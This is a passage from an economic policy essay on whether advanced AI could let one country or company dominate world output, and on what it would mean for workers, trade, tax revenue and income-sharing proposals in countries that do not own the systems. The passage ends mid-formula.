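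Kokotajlo's argument depends on other countries being slow to copy the leader's technology. Foreign engineers who take apart a new robot might need months to understand it and set up their own production. If superintelligence had sped up the leader's progress a hundredfold, the robot would be obsolete before they finished. Leaks would also become rarer as AI systems replaced the staff who know the secrets. Kokotajlo used Israel as his example of a small leader. He withdrew a version in which the United States had more than ten times as much compute as Israel, because he thought the United States would catch up fast. Instead, he assumed that Israel had a six-month lead, which he admitted was unlikely.

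Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, rented from American companies or supplied by a Chinese developer some months behind. If AI speeds up invention, it should also speed up copying, which is easier because the copier starts with a working example. Kokotajlo replied that at such a pace, AI six months out of date would be hopelessly uncompetitive, and that the leader would keep its best systems for itself.

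Davidson conceded part of this. He estimated that, in the kind of rapid software progress *AI 2027* describes, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each much cleverer and thinking four times as fast. He agreed that German companies using Chinese AI might then copy too slowly to keep up. But he expected the burst of software progress to end eventually, and the followers to then obtain AI about as good as the leader's. They could still catch up unless the leader by then owned more than half of the world's machinery, weighted by its usefulness for further growth.

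The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast factories and robots can multiply. Kokotajlo expects them to multiply so fast that a six-month lead would be enough. Davidson thinks it is hard to know whether the stock of machinery could double in under three months so soon after the software burst. He also expects firms such as ASML to have a lot of bargaining power, because they could wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligence could buy such a company, hire away its staff or outbid it for its suppliers. Nobody has direct evidence on any of this. World output now doubles about every 30 years, so a stock of machinery that doubled every month would grow about 360 times as fast as the economy does today.

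Whether a single company could outgrow the world depends on the same race. In an appendix, Davidson imagines an AI company that monopolises the best models and then tries to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital (factories, machines and buildings) before a rival catches up. He values the world's capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual output, so the company could not simply buy it. If it started with $1 trillion of capital that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

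Davidson himself estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, which would turn the $1 trillion into only $1.7 trillion in nine months, so he would bet against the company. He later decided that he should have considered the stronger AI that would follow a burst of software progress, and raised his estimate of the company's chances. A company has an advantage over a country because it can refuse sales that help its rivals without having to control thousands of competing exporters. However, its own government would have strong reasons to intervene before the company controlled most of the world's industry.

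### Resources in space

Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. Davidson argues that a country able to build on a large scale in space could gain control of far more resources than exist on Earth. Its share of world output would then depend on how countries acquired those resources. If they took resources in proportion to their economies, a country with 60% of world output would get about 60% of them, and its relative position would not change. If the first to arrive could exclude the others, the same country might take more than 90%.

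Space could matter even without such an advantage, because it could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the leader was producing 90% of world output when technology approached its ultimate limits. The leader would have little left to invent, so other countries could gradually catch up. But if the leader had already taken 90% of the solar system's resources, the others could match its technology and still remain far poorer.

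This route also undermines one attraction of Davidson's scenario, that a country might become dominant without breaking any international norm. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space. A country could gather solar energy without making a formal claim, but other states would surely object if it took nearly all of it.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

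In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues from earlier industrial revolutions that technologies used across the whole economy, such as electricity, most benefit the countries that spread them widely, wherever the breakthroughs happened. Spreading them takes decades and depends more on large numbers of competent engineers than on a few brilliant inventors. Germany led the new chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power, which Ding attributes to its success in spreading machine tools and standardised production. Japan later excelled in electronics without overtaking the United States, where computers spread through more of the economy.

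If Ding is right, a country could own the best AI and still gain less than one that used it better. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that Israel and Singapore already use Anthropic's Claude more per person than any other country, including the United States, where it is made. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that most US firms used AI lightly or not at all in mid-2026. Adoption may be slower still in other countries. Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than 50% of the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

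Ding's examples may be a poor guide to full labour automation. People had to learn to use electric motors and computers, and firms had to reorganise around them, which is why so much depended on ordinary engineers. An AI system that could do an engineer's job might do much of that adaptation itself. Owners could also restrict access to AI more easily than a nineteenth-century manufacturer could stop foreigners from getting a machine tool. His argument applies best to the years before machines can do nearly all work, when the leading country still has to persuade its own hospitals, builders and shops to change how they operate.

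### What economists expect

Forethought's essay acknowledges that most economists do not expect even AGI to speed up growth much. One reason for doubt is that AI may help only parts of the economy. *From AI boom to economic bust*, an October 2026 opinion article from Oxford in The Korea Times, estimates that manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the American and British economies. If AI doubled productivity in all three and changed nothing else, total output would see a one-off rise of only 20%. The article expects little effect on care, construction or hospitality. This is a serious objection to forecasts based on office software, but it leaves out the machines that full labour automation would require, which would also build houses and look after the elderly.

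The data show no sign of an acceleration yet. Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effect on overall American productivity growth appeared small, and attributed the recent improvement mostly to causes that predated the spread of generative AI. The sceptics would predict this, but Davidson's equation also produces little change in the early stages, so the data are so far consistent with both views.

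The Council of Economic Advisers asks in a report whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence", historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the others. Most of the report tracks current investment in AI, the performance of models and how widely people use them. On most of these measures, it ranks the United States first, China second and the EU third. Private AI investment in 2024, for example, was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. The report also reviews estimates of how much AI will add to output. For the United States, these range from about 1% over ten years, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to between 20% and 45%, by Aldasoro and colleagues. The Council argues that the lowest estimates already look too low, because AI investment added an annualised 1.3% to American output in the first half of 2025. But building a data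 centre raises output during construction, whether or not the data centre later makes anyone more productive.

The estimates also assume that AI replaces only some human labour. The Council leaves AGI outside its analysis, apart from citing a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines can do every human task and output grows by 45% a year. Because the assumptions differ, that growth rate is not directly comparable with the 1% gain. At 45% a year, an economy doubles in just under two years, about the speed at which Davidson's 14-year lead would become overwhelming.

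In *The Global Impact of AI*, IMF economists Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) compare the effects of AI across countries. They start with the productivity gain AI might bring and scale it for each country by three factors: how many of its jobs involve work AI can affect, how ready its institutions and workers are, and whether it can obtain the technology. They then feed the results into a model of the world economy. The table shows how much higher output would be after ten years than in a world without these gains, if every country had full access to AI.

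| Country group | High productivity case | Low productivity case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia and elsewhere | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

They write in their summary that the effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. In their figures, only the United States gains twice as much as low-income countries when all countries have full access. When they assume that export restrictions halve the productivity gains of poor and emerging countries other than China, the American gain is more than three times that of low-income countries. Using data from 56 economies and 16 industries, Gambacorta,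 Kharroubi and colleagues also expect generative AI to favour richer countries in the short run (*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*).

These differences would barely change the balance between countries. If American output rose by 5.4% and world output by nearly 4%, an American share of 25% of world output would increase by less than half a percentage point. This result doesn't rule out Davidson's scenario, however, because the model has no feedback loop in which AI produces more AI workers. The model also represents labour markets crudely and leaves out unemployment.

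Anthropic's economists have modelled a case closer to that scenario, though only for the United States and without robots that could automate manual work. According to Yeni Şafak's *AI set to boost US economy while widening income inequality*, in their most extreme case AI does virtually all tasks by itself, growth reaches as much as 15% a year, and American output in 2030 is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI. If nothing changed elsewhere, the American share of world output would rise from 25% to about 31%, still far short of half. Anthropic sells AI, but its mildest case puts the gain at only 1.6%.

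A country could also pass half of world output without superexponential growth, if it grew much faster than the others for long enough. Amodei has predicted American growth of 10–15% a year, according to The Korea Times. If the rest of the world kept growing at 3%, the United States would reach half of world output in about 17 years at 10% growth, or 10 years at 15%. That would require other countries to go a decade or more without renting or copying enough of the technology to speed up their own growth.

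## What would happen to workers in countries that do not own the systems?

A country can fall far behind the leader in output while its people earn as much as before. Their wages depend more directly on whether employers or customers can get the same work from a machine for less.

### The wage ceiling

If a machine can do a task as well as a person for a total cost of c, no employer who can use the machine will pay a person more than c for that task. The wage may be lower than c if many people compete for the work.

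Suppose a hypothetical programmer in Nairobi charges an American client $20 an hour, and a rented cluster of chips can do ten hours of her work in one hour. If compute is scarce and other users bid for it, the cluster might rent for $300 an hour. The machine then costs $30 for each hour of her work, so the client keeps her, and she could even raise her price. If new data centres bring the rent down to $10, the machine costs only $1 for each hour of her work. Even though her skills haven't changed, she would have to cut her price by 95% to keep the client.

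The total cost includes supervision. If the client's own engineer costs $60 an hour and spends five minutes checking each hour's worth of machine code, that adds $5 and the ceiling rises to $6. Human wages can therefore stay higher when systems are unreliable than the price of compute alone would suggest. The ceiling applies to individual tasks rather than whole jobs. If the programmer spends half her day working out what the client needs, and no machine can do that, her pay for that half may stay the same or rise.

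The supplier may charge much more than the machine costs to run. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models the price of foreign AI as the outcome of bargaining, in which the supplier takes a share of what the buyer saves by not hiring a person. If the programmer charges $20, the machine costs $1 and the supplier takes half the saving, the client pays $10.50. If the supplier takes nine tenths, the client pays $18.10. The programmer loses the work in both cases. She could offer to work for $15, but the supplier could undercut any price above $1.

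In the long run, the ceiling on wages depends on what it costs to build more machines. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), the economists Korinek and Stiglitz consider the extreme case in which machines and workers are perfect substitutes. The return that investors require on machines then determines wages. Korinek and Stiglitz write this return as ρ + δ + ηg, where ρ is people's impatience, δ the rate at which machines wear out, g the growth of consumption and η how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. With illustrative values of 2%, 20% and 3% for the three terms, a $20,000 machine has to earn 25% of its price, or $5,000, a year. If it does one worker's job for 8,000 hours a year, the ceiling is about 63 cents an hour plus the cost of electricity. Further gains in productivity go to the owners of whatever is still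 scarce, such as land and minerals.

### Does comparative advantage protect workers?

Many economists argue that people will keep some work even if machines are better at everything. They cite comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade when each specialises in what it does relatively well. As long as compute is limited, its owners will use it where it is worth most and leave other work to people.

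Suppose an hour of machine time can do either ten hours of the programmer's work or two hours of tutoring by video. The machine is better at both, but its advantage in tutoring is much smaller, so she should become a tutor. The table shows the most anyone would pay her.

| Rent for an hour of machine time | Ceiling for an hour of programming | Ceiling for an hour of tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $30 | $150 |
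| $10 | $1 | $5 |
| $2 | $0.20 | $1 |

Comparative advantage does not ensure that a worker's wage covers the cost of living. Suppose a tutor needs $3 an hour to live, and a machine can do an hour of her work in half an hour. If machine time rents for $10 an hour, she can earn up to $5 an hour, which is enough to live on. If it rents for $2, tutoring is still her best choice and her pupils still gain from hiring her, but she earns at most $1.

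Wages therefore depend largely on how long compute stays scarce. New uses could keep it expensive for years even as the number of chips grows, for example if drug companies paid $300 an hour for machine time. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, notes that Korinek and Suh have modelled transitions to AGI in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse.

People in a poor country could also go on working for one another much as they do today. People in Nairobi, for example, could still go to a human barber. But the country has to pay for imported fuel and medicine by selling things that foreigners want, so losing exports can hurt even people whose jobs no machine can do.

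### How lost exports spread through an economy

A country might earn $40 billion a year abroad, including $10 billion from programming and call centres, and spend the full $40 billion on imports. If foreign clients replace $6 billion of these services with AI, the country can no longer pay for the same imports. Foreigners also need less of its currency, so the currency falls. If the price of a dollar rises from 100 pesos to 125, imported fuel costs 25% more in pesos, and farmers who buy it become poorer even though AI has not replaced their work.

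A weaker currency usually helps exporters win back customers. It would help the country's coffee growers and hotels, whose prices would fall for foreigners, but it would do little for the programmers. A programmer who charged the peso equivalent of $20 an hour would now cost the client $16, while the machine costs $1.

The displaced programmers and call-centre workers would look for jobs in shops, taxis and care homes. The extra applicants would put pressure on pay there, and so would a loss of customers, because people who have lost good salaries take fewer taxis. In Levy Yeyati's model, workers move into services that only people can provide until wages fall to the lowest level at which paid work is worth taking. After that, further displacement reduces paid hours.

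Firms that sell only to local customers can add to the problem. When an accounting firm in São Paulo replaces staff with a foreign AI system, part of its customers' money goes abroad, and the country needs export income to cover the payment. Levy Yeyati derives an equation for a country whose trade balances:

E = (1 − μT) YT / (γT + γN μN)

E is total spending, and YT is the country's output of tradable goods. Producers of tradable goods pay a share μT of their revenue to foreign AI suppliers, and local service firms pay a share μN. The share of spending that goes to tradable goods is γT, and the share that goes to local services that can use AI is γN.

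Suppose a country produces tradable goods worth 30, and its people spend 30% of their money on tradable goods and 40% on local services. If nobody uses foreign AI, total spending is 100. Now suppose the local service firms start sending 20% of their revenue abroad to pay for AI, which takes 8% of total spending. Tradable output must then cover 38% of spending instead of 30%, so if it stays at 30, spending falls to about 79. Tradable output would have to rise by 27% to bring spending back to 100. Living standards would fall by less than spending, because AI would make some services cheaper. Levy Yeyati finds that consumption can rise even when income falls.

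Levy Yeyati uses Brazil's national accounts to estimate how much of the saving from foreign AI the buyer must keep for the country to gain, assuming that wages have reached the floor. If the supplier takes more than about 15% of the saving, further use of foreign AI in local services reduces the value that Brazil's economy adds, measured at constant prices, however little the AI costs to run. For tradable goods, the figure is about 66%, because exporters can use AI to expand and earn the foreign currency to pay for it, whereas a local accountant can't. The accounts predate generative AI, and Levy Yeyati had no data on what share of the saving suppliers take, so the comparison between the two sectors is more informative than either number. It suggests that competition among American suppliers matters a great deal to Brazilian workers.

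*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a Latin American economy in which about half of workers are informal, meaning that they work outside labour law and the tax system. Only formal firms use imported AI. When AI replaces formal workers, cheaper AI reduces demand for them and raises the informal share of the labour force. But when AI makes formal workers more useful, cheaper AI raises formal employment, wages and investment. Many of today's tools may have this second effect, but full labour automation would, by definition, replace workers.

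Korinek and Stiglitz show that automation can make a whole country poorer while making the world richer. In their simplest model, a poor country exports only labour-intensive goods, and richer countries combine these with capital to produce what everyone consumes. Automation gives capital a larger role in production, and whether the poor country gains or loses depends on how much capital the world has. If capital's share of income rises from 30% to 40%, and the world has twice the capital per worker at which the new technology starts to raise output, world output rises by 7%, but wages and the poor country's income fall by 8%. With eight times that level of capital, output rises enough to increase wages by more than 5%.

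Wages can recover as investors build more capital, provided that production still needs workers, though Korinek and Stiglitz find that the fall in wages can be permanent when land or minerals are scarce. A government could in principle compensate people who lose from automation by taxing those who gain, but here those who gain live in another country, and no world government exists to tax them.

### The path South Korea took

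Many poor countries have relied on cheap labour to become richer. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) gives South Korea as the classic example. Its output per person rose from $67 in 1953 to $33,000 in 2020. It exported textiles in the 1960s, moved into heavy industry in the 1970s and built an electronics industry in the 1980s. At each stage it earned export income through labour arbitrage, doing work more cheaply than richer countries could. A garment worker who earns $3 a day costs a fiftieth as much as an American who earns $150. Factory workers also learned skills that they took to other firms or used to start their own.

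AI could close this path in three ways, according to AI Frontiers. It could take over the office work that some countries hope will let them skip manufacturing. Kenya, for instance, wants to add a million jobs in outsourced business services within five years. Automation could also make factories so expensive that low wages no longer make up for a lack of capital. Finally, export industries could employ fewer people, which would leave fewer workers able to learn from them.

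The evidence for these three effects is uneven. Software already does some call-centre work, and copying it costs almost nothing. AI Frontiers concedes that it is too early for concrete evidence on manufacturing. Poor countries were already finding it harder to industrialise before generative AI, so AI will not be the cause of every factory closure. South Korea also had strong institutions and American support, which many countries with cheap labour lack.

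The wage ceiling could stop a country's progress even if nobody lost their job. Suppose a robot costs $5,000 a year and, working three shifts, replaces three garment workers, or about $1,700 per worker. Someone earning $3 a day for 300 days a year costs $900, so the factory keeps her. But her pay for that work can never rise above about $1,700. To earn more, she would have to move to work that machines do less cheaply. South Korean workers moved up in this way for decades, but with full labour automation there would be no better job to move to.

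Korinek and Stiglitz describe a worse outcome for a crowded country that exports manufactured goods and imports much of its food. If machines make those goods more cheaply, its factory workers' wages could fall below what they need to survive. Better farming might help, but perhaps not enough to feed a population that has come to rely on imported food. They present this as a risk rather than a forecast. They also think countries such as China, which no longer rely so heavily on cheap labour, may be among the winners.

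### Who would be replaced first?

Anton Leicht, in *AI, Jobs, and the Rest of the World*, expects AI to disrupt jobs earlier and more severely outside the United States, because he thinks Americans will be quicker to use AI as a tool, which will make them harder to replace. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, can process 20 insurance claims a day, while a clerk with AI tools can process 15 and a clerk without them 5. Replacing the clerk without AI tools with an agent quadruples output, while replacing the clerk who has them adds only a third. Leicht also suspects that many of the jobs created by new uses of AI will be in the United States.

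He acknowledges that tools can eliminate jobs too, since an employer whose clerks process three times as many claims may need fewer clerks. But his argument leaves out differences in pay. If an American with AI tools costs $200 a day and processes 15 claims, each claim costs about $13. If a clerk in Manila without the tools costs $20 a day and processes five, each costs $4. An AI agent that costs $10 per claim would replace the American but not the Filipino. To replace both, it would have to cost less than $4 per claim. Americans also may not be the heaviest users of AI, since Israelis and Singaporeans already use Claude more per person.

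The opposing view is that people in poorer countries are safer because so many of them farm, build or provide services in person. The World Bank estimates that AI could automate only about 4.5% of jobs in developing economies, and almost none in many low-income countries, according to an interview with the director of its 2026 World Development Report, *Can AI do in a decade what might otherwise take a century?*. The Bank also thinks AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, according to EconoTimes' *World Bank Says Local Readiness Will Shape AI Gains in Developing Economies* (2026). Leicht doubts that such differences matter much between rich countries, because the United States doesn't have a much larger share of office workers than other major economies. His argument may hold for a rich country such as Germany, but it is much weaker for a poor one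 such as Ethiopia.

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) supports parts of both views. The study used a language model to judge whether existing technology could feasibly take over a meaningful part of each of 18,797 work tasks in each of 124 economies. The share of tasks exposed in this way ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China and generally rose with income. But in a larger proportion of poorer countries' exposed tasks, the technology would replace workers without also offering a way to help them. The estimates cover robots and ordinary software as well as AI. They are the language model's judgements, though they improved predictions of firms' actual use of technology in most of the countries where the researchers tested them.

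Such estimates probably understate the danger to exporters. A lack of machinery or digital records may protect a clerk at a local firm in Manila, but a call centre there can still lose its work if its client in Chicago automates it. Exporters may also employ only a few per cent of a country's workers but earn much of its foreign currency. People who do office work for foreign clients would probably lose their jobs first, followed by workers at the local businesses that depend on their spending. Farmers and builders would be safer until cheap, capable robots arrived.

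### What has happened to employment so far

The best-known evidence comes from the United States, where Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do or help with, and divided them into five groups. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and had grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025.

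Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms in the sample rose by about 6%. The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, and the researchers found no sign that dismissals had caused it. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly used it to assist their own work.

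Other explanations are possible. Google economists blamed higher interest rates for the original finding, as Fortune (2026) reported. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed occupations. The gap was about 18 percentage points, and adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changed it. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. Adjusting for remote work reduced it to 15 points.

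Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points. After all three adjustments, the remaining 8 points were no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI may have reduced demand for young graduates. But much of what AI does well is graduate work, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect. The exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT was released, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but the 19% figure does not measure its effect.

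Studies of whole economies find smaller effects. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Ruan cites Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that workers adopted chatbots rapidly but their earnings and recorded hours hardly changed in the first years. These results are compatible with the Stanford finding. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the Stanford sample, so even a large fall in their employment would barely change the total.

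The widest international comparison is an IMF working paper, described in SunStar's *IMF*, which uses more than 700 million online job advertisements from 110 economies. Demand for workers in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by nearly 10% relative to other occupations towards the end of the period studied. The fall was largest in advanced economies, smaller in emerging ones, and too small to distinguish from chance in low-income countries. A separate IMF study of 19 Asian economies also found little effect in the poorer ones, according to The Indian Express' *IMF data shows hiring trends across Asia fell 10% in AI-exposed roles*.

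So far, the pattern fits Leicht's prediction less well than it fits the view that poorer countries are sheltered. If American clients had already replaced foreign contractors on a large scale, demand for exposed workers in emerging economies should have fallen sharply too. But job advertisements measure hiring, so an outsourcing firm that stops replacing people who leave could shrink for some time before the loss appeared in national employment figures.

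The IMF researchers also found that the fall in demand levelled off once AI could do tasks that take a person about an hour, even though the systems could later do much longer ones. This may be partly because firms still need people to direct and check the systems. In the Asian data, only about 6% of firms asked for AI skills in their job advertisements, and those firms increased hiring faster than the others, even in exposed occupations.

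## Would the gains reach other countries?

A country whose exporters lose work to foreign AI could still gain overall if enough of the new wealth reached it in other ways. Its people might buy cheaper goods or own shares in the firms that profit, and its government might tax those firms' sales. The leading country might give away some of its income. Poorer countries might also automate later and grow quickly.

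### Cheaper goods, and who keeps the saving

If AI halves the cost of making machinery and sellers pass the saving on, a country that exports coffee and imports machinery can buy twice as much machinery with the same harvest. A country that exports call-centre work also pays less for its imports, but it earns less from its exports because AI can do the same work. But low costs don't guarantee low prices. A pill that costs ten cents to make can sell for hundreds of dollars while a patent protects it.

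The price of AI depends on how many firms sell it. Suppose a Thai airline pays $10 million a year to staff who answer customers and keep the accounts, and AI can do the work at a running cost of $1 million. A single American seller can charge just under $10 million, so the airline saves almost nothing and about $9 million a year in profit goes to the United States. If two sellers with equally good systems undercut each other to win the contract, the price falls towards $1 million and the airline keeps most of the saving. If airlines also compete with one another, passengers get much of that saving as lower fares, though the staff lose their jobs in every case.

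A weaker rival can limit prices too. If an open-weight Chinese model can do the airline's work for $3 million, an American seller can charge much more than that only if its own system does the job better.

Sellers can't charge only their running costs for long, because they also have to pay for training. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) attributes the small number of leading developers to the cost of training. Leicht accepts that general-purpose models may become interchangeable, but doubts that AI agents will. Each developer has its own way of training agents for particular jobs in purpose-built practice environments. An airline that had rebuilt its booking system around one agent might accept a large price rise before switching to another.

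Competition among developers would also do little for foreign buyers if chips stayed scarce. Developers would bid up the price of compute, so the gains would go to chip designers and cloud companies, many of them American. Growiec and colleagues expect something similar in the long run. In their model, software spreads easily to any suitable hardware, so once AI can do all essential tasks, AI software's share of income falls towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital. American companies could own the factories even if most of them stay outside the United States, as Davidson expects.

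### Owning part of the leader

Foreigners can share in the profits by buying stock. If an AI company earned $2 trillion a year and a country's pension funds held 1% of it, their part of the profit would be $20 billion. This works only if the company accepts foreign investors and the American government lets them keep their returns. Investors would also gain more by buying early, because once the market expects enormous profits, the share price already includes them.

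A few people own most shares. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the Gini coefficient of share ownership in the United States is above 0.9, compared with 0.42 for income before redistribution. A coefficient of 0 means everyone has the same amount, and 1 means one person has everything. Most people in poor countries own no shares, so profits from abroad would reach them only if a public fund invested on their behalf or their government taxed local shareholders.

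### Losing tax revenue twice

Leicht argues that most governments would lose tax revenue because income would move to the United States and much of what remained would shift from wages to profits, which governments generally tax at lower rates.

Suppose a European firm spends €50,000 a year on an employee, and the state collects 40% of that, or €20,000, in income tax and social contributions. The firm replaces her with an American AI service that costs €30,000 a year, so its profit rises by €20,000. The state taxes that profit at 25% and collects €5,000. Half of the €15,000 loss comes from the lower tax rate, since the state would have collected only €12,500 even if the whole €50,000 had become domestic profit. The other half comes from the €30,000 that went to a company that pays its profit tax elsewhere.

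To collect €20,000 again, the state would need the firm's profit to rise by €80,000. That could happen if AI helped the firm expand, but Leicht expects many countries to lose revenue even if their economies grow. He thinks they would struggle to raise corporate tax rates, because even small increases can reduce investment and would also raise taxes on firms that make little use of AI.

The loss would be smaller if the employee found another job and paid tax on her new wages. It would also be smaller if competition among AI sellers lowered the price. If the service cost €5,000, the firm's profit would rise by €45,000 and the state would collect €11,250. Leicht also leaves out taxes on spending. Italy charges value-added tax on a product sold in Milan whether a person in Turin or a machine in Texas did the work. This revenue should last longer than revenue from taxes on wages, though it would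 shrink if people who lost their jobs spent less.

Leicht's argument is strongest for rich countries that tax wages heavily, because a government that collects little from wages loses less when income shifts from wages to profits. The United States would lose wage taxes too, and Growiec and colleagues warn that without international cooperation, technology companies could move profits to tax havens. But the American government could tax more of the profits than other governments, and would have more power over the companies that earn them.

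### Taxing American sales

A digital services tax is a charge on a company's sales in a country, whether or not it reports a profit there. France has had one since 2019. The rate is 3% of revenue from certain digital services, for companies with more than €25 million of such revenue in France and €750 million worldwide (Jacobs, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs on any country imposing digital services taxes*). French lawmakers have proposed doubling the rate. These taxes target businesses such as online advertising and marketplaces, so governments might have to extend them to rented AI.

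At 3%, the tax would raise €900 from the €30,000 AI service. The state would need a rate of 25% to recover the €7,500 it lost when the income moved abroad. The American seller might also pass the tax on to the European firm. Competing sellers with thin margins would have to raise their prices to cover it, but a monopolist that already charges as much as its customers will pay couldn't easily do so. The tax therefore works best where competition has failed to bring prices down.

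The larger obstacle is retaliation. On 26 June 2026, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies, whatever trade deals it has signed. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) reports that more than a dozen countries had already introduced such taxes. A country that sells the United States €40 billion of goods a year would risk a 100% tariff on all of them to raise €1 billion in tax.

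The Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's earlier tariffs in February, but his administration has since turned to Section 301, which lets it act against foreign trade practices it considers unreasonable. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) describes a proposal in November to use it against 14 economies, including the EU, over excess manufacturing capacity. Fines may provoke the same response as taxes. After the EU fined Google €890 million, Trump said he would open a Section 301 investigation (Ingham, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*, 2026).

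In November António Costa, president of the European Council, proposed an EU-wide digital tax to help fund the EU's next long-term budget. TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* lists France, Spain, Denmark and Italy as supporters of digital taxes, and Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands as reluctant. All member states would have to agree to the proposal. American pressure has not ended digital taxes, but it has made them riskier to introduce or raise. At present rates, they would replace only a small part of the revenue lost to automation.

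### Who can demand a share

Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that other countries have more to fear from AI than Americans do. A central reason is that a call-centre worker in Manila who loses his job to AI can't vote in American elections for a candidate who promises to tax AI companies, as a displaced American worker can. The American government could tax the developers, take them over or suppress automation, so the developers have good reason to offer displaced voters something before it acts. Foreign governments have much less power over the developers.

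American politicians might even welcome the losses abroad. Leicht imagines them celebrating the return of office work that companies had moved overseas, even though AI agents would do it. He compares the displaced foreign workers to Detroit's car workers, for whom the rest of the world took no responsibility.

The countries on Leicht's "periphery" would go on producing and trading without becoming destitute, and their people might live better than they do now. But their exports, such as Milanese suits, would buy a smaller and smaller share of what the leading economy made, and companies would design new products mainly for the richest customers. Those countries would also have little say in how the technology developed.

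Voting gives Americans a way to demand a share of the gains, but it doesn't guarantee one, because the owners of AI companies could spend heavily on lobbying. Foreigners also have some influence as long as the companies want their business. Leicht's argument is more convincing about taxes and welfare payments, which voters decide, than about prices, which depend more on competition.

### Proposals to share the income

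The best-known proposal for firms is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford put forward in 2020. An AI company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they became enormous, for example more than 1% of world output. The promise costs little while such profits seem unlikely, so firms should be more willing to make it early. The clause would bind only firms that signed it, and no leading developer is known to have done so. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for its nonprofit parent, but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

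Other proposals would spread ownership. Growiec and colleagues describe one by Korinek and Lockwood that would distribute shares in AI companies widely among the population. Another, by Garman, would make large firms transfer part of their stock market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares". Garman suggests basing each firm's contribution on its sales in the country, so that a firm couldn't avoid paying by moving abroad. If Brazil adopted that rule, American companies would owe contributions on their Brazilian sales, and the American government would probably treat it as another digital services tax. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their holdings, or ownership would become concentrated again.

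They also cite Yuval Noah Harari's view that if machines could do all work, the world would need a globally administered basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. No international body has the power to tax American companies to fund one, and Leicht sees little chance that the American government will do so. No country has adopted a permanent basic income even for its own citizens. None of these proposals obliges the United States to share anything.

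Even a small transfer could matter if growth accelerated sharply. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from a philanthropic funder, counts 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries other than China, with an average income of $4,200. If the United States gave them 1% of its present output, each would receive about $50 a year, or about $500 if American output rose tenfold.

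### Catch-up growth

Poor countries could gain far more by automating their own economies. Coefficient Giving estimates what they would lose by doing so ten years after the leading economies, among which it includes China. Its model treats production as a long list of tasks, each done by people or by machines:

Y = (K / f)^f × (L / (1 − f))^(1 − f)

Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and f is the share of tasks that machines do. As f approaches 1, the shortage of workers stops limiting output, as in Davidson's model.

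*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) assumes that the leading economies reach full automation over 15 years, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. In this scenario, their growth rises from 2% to 18% a year. According to a technical note in the essay, the 18% figure comes from simulations by Korinek and Suh in which people eventually invest 56% of output.

Poor countries follow the same path later, partly because machines save employers less where wages are low. Borrowing is also more expensive there, and electricity is often less reliable. Latham-Proença expresses the delay in years as

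D = h × log2(R)

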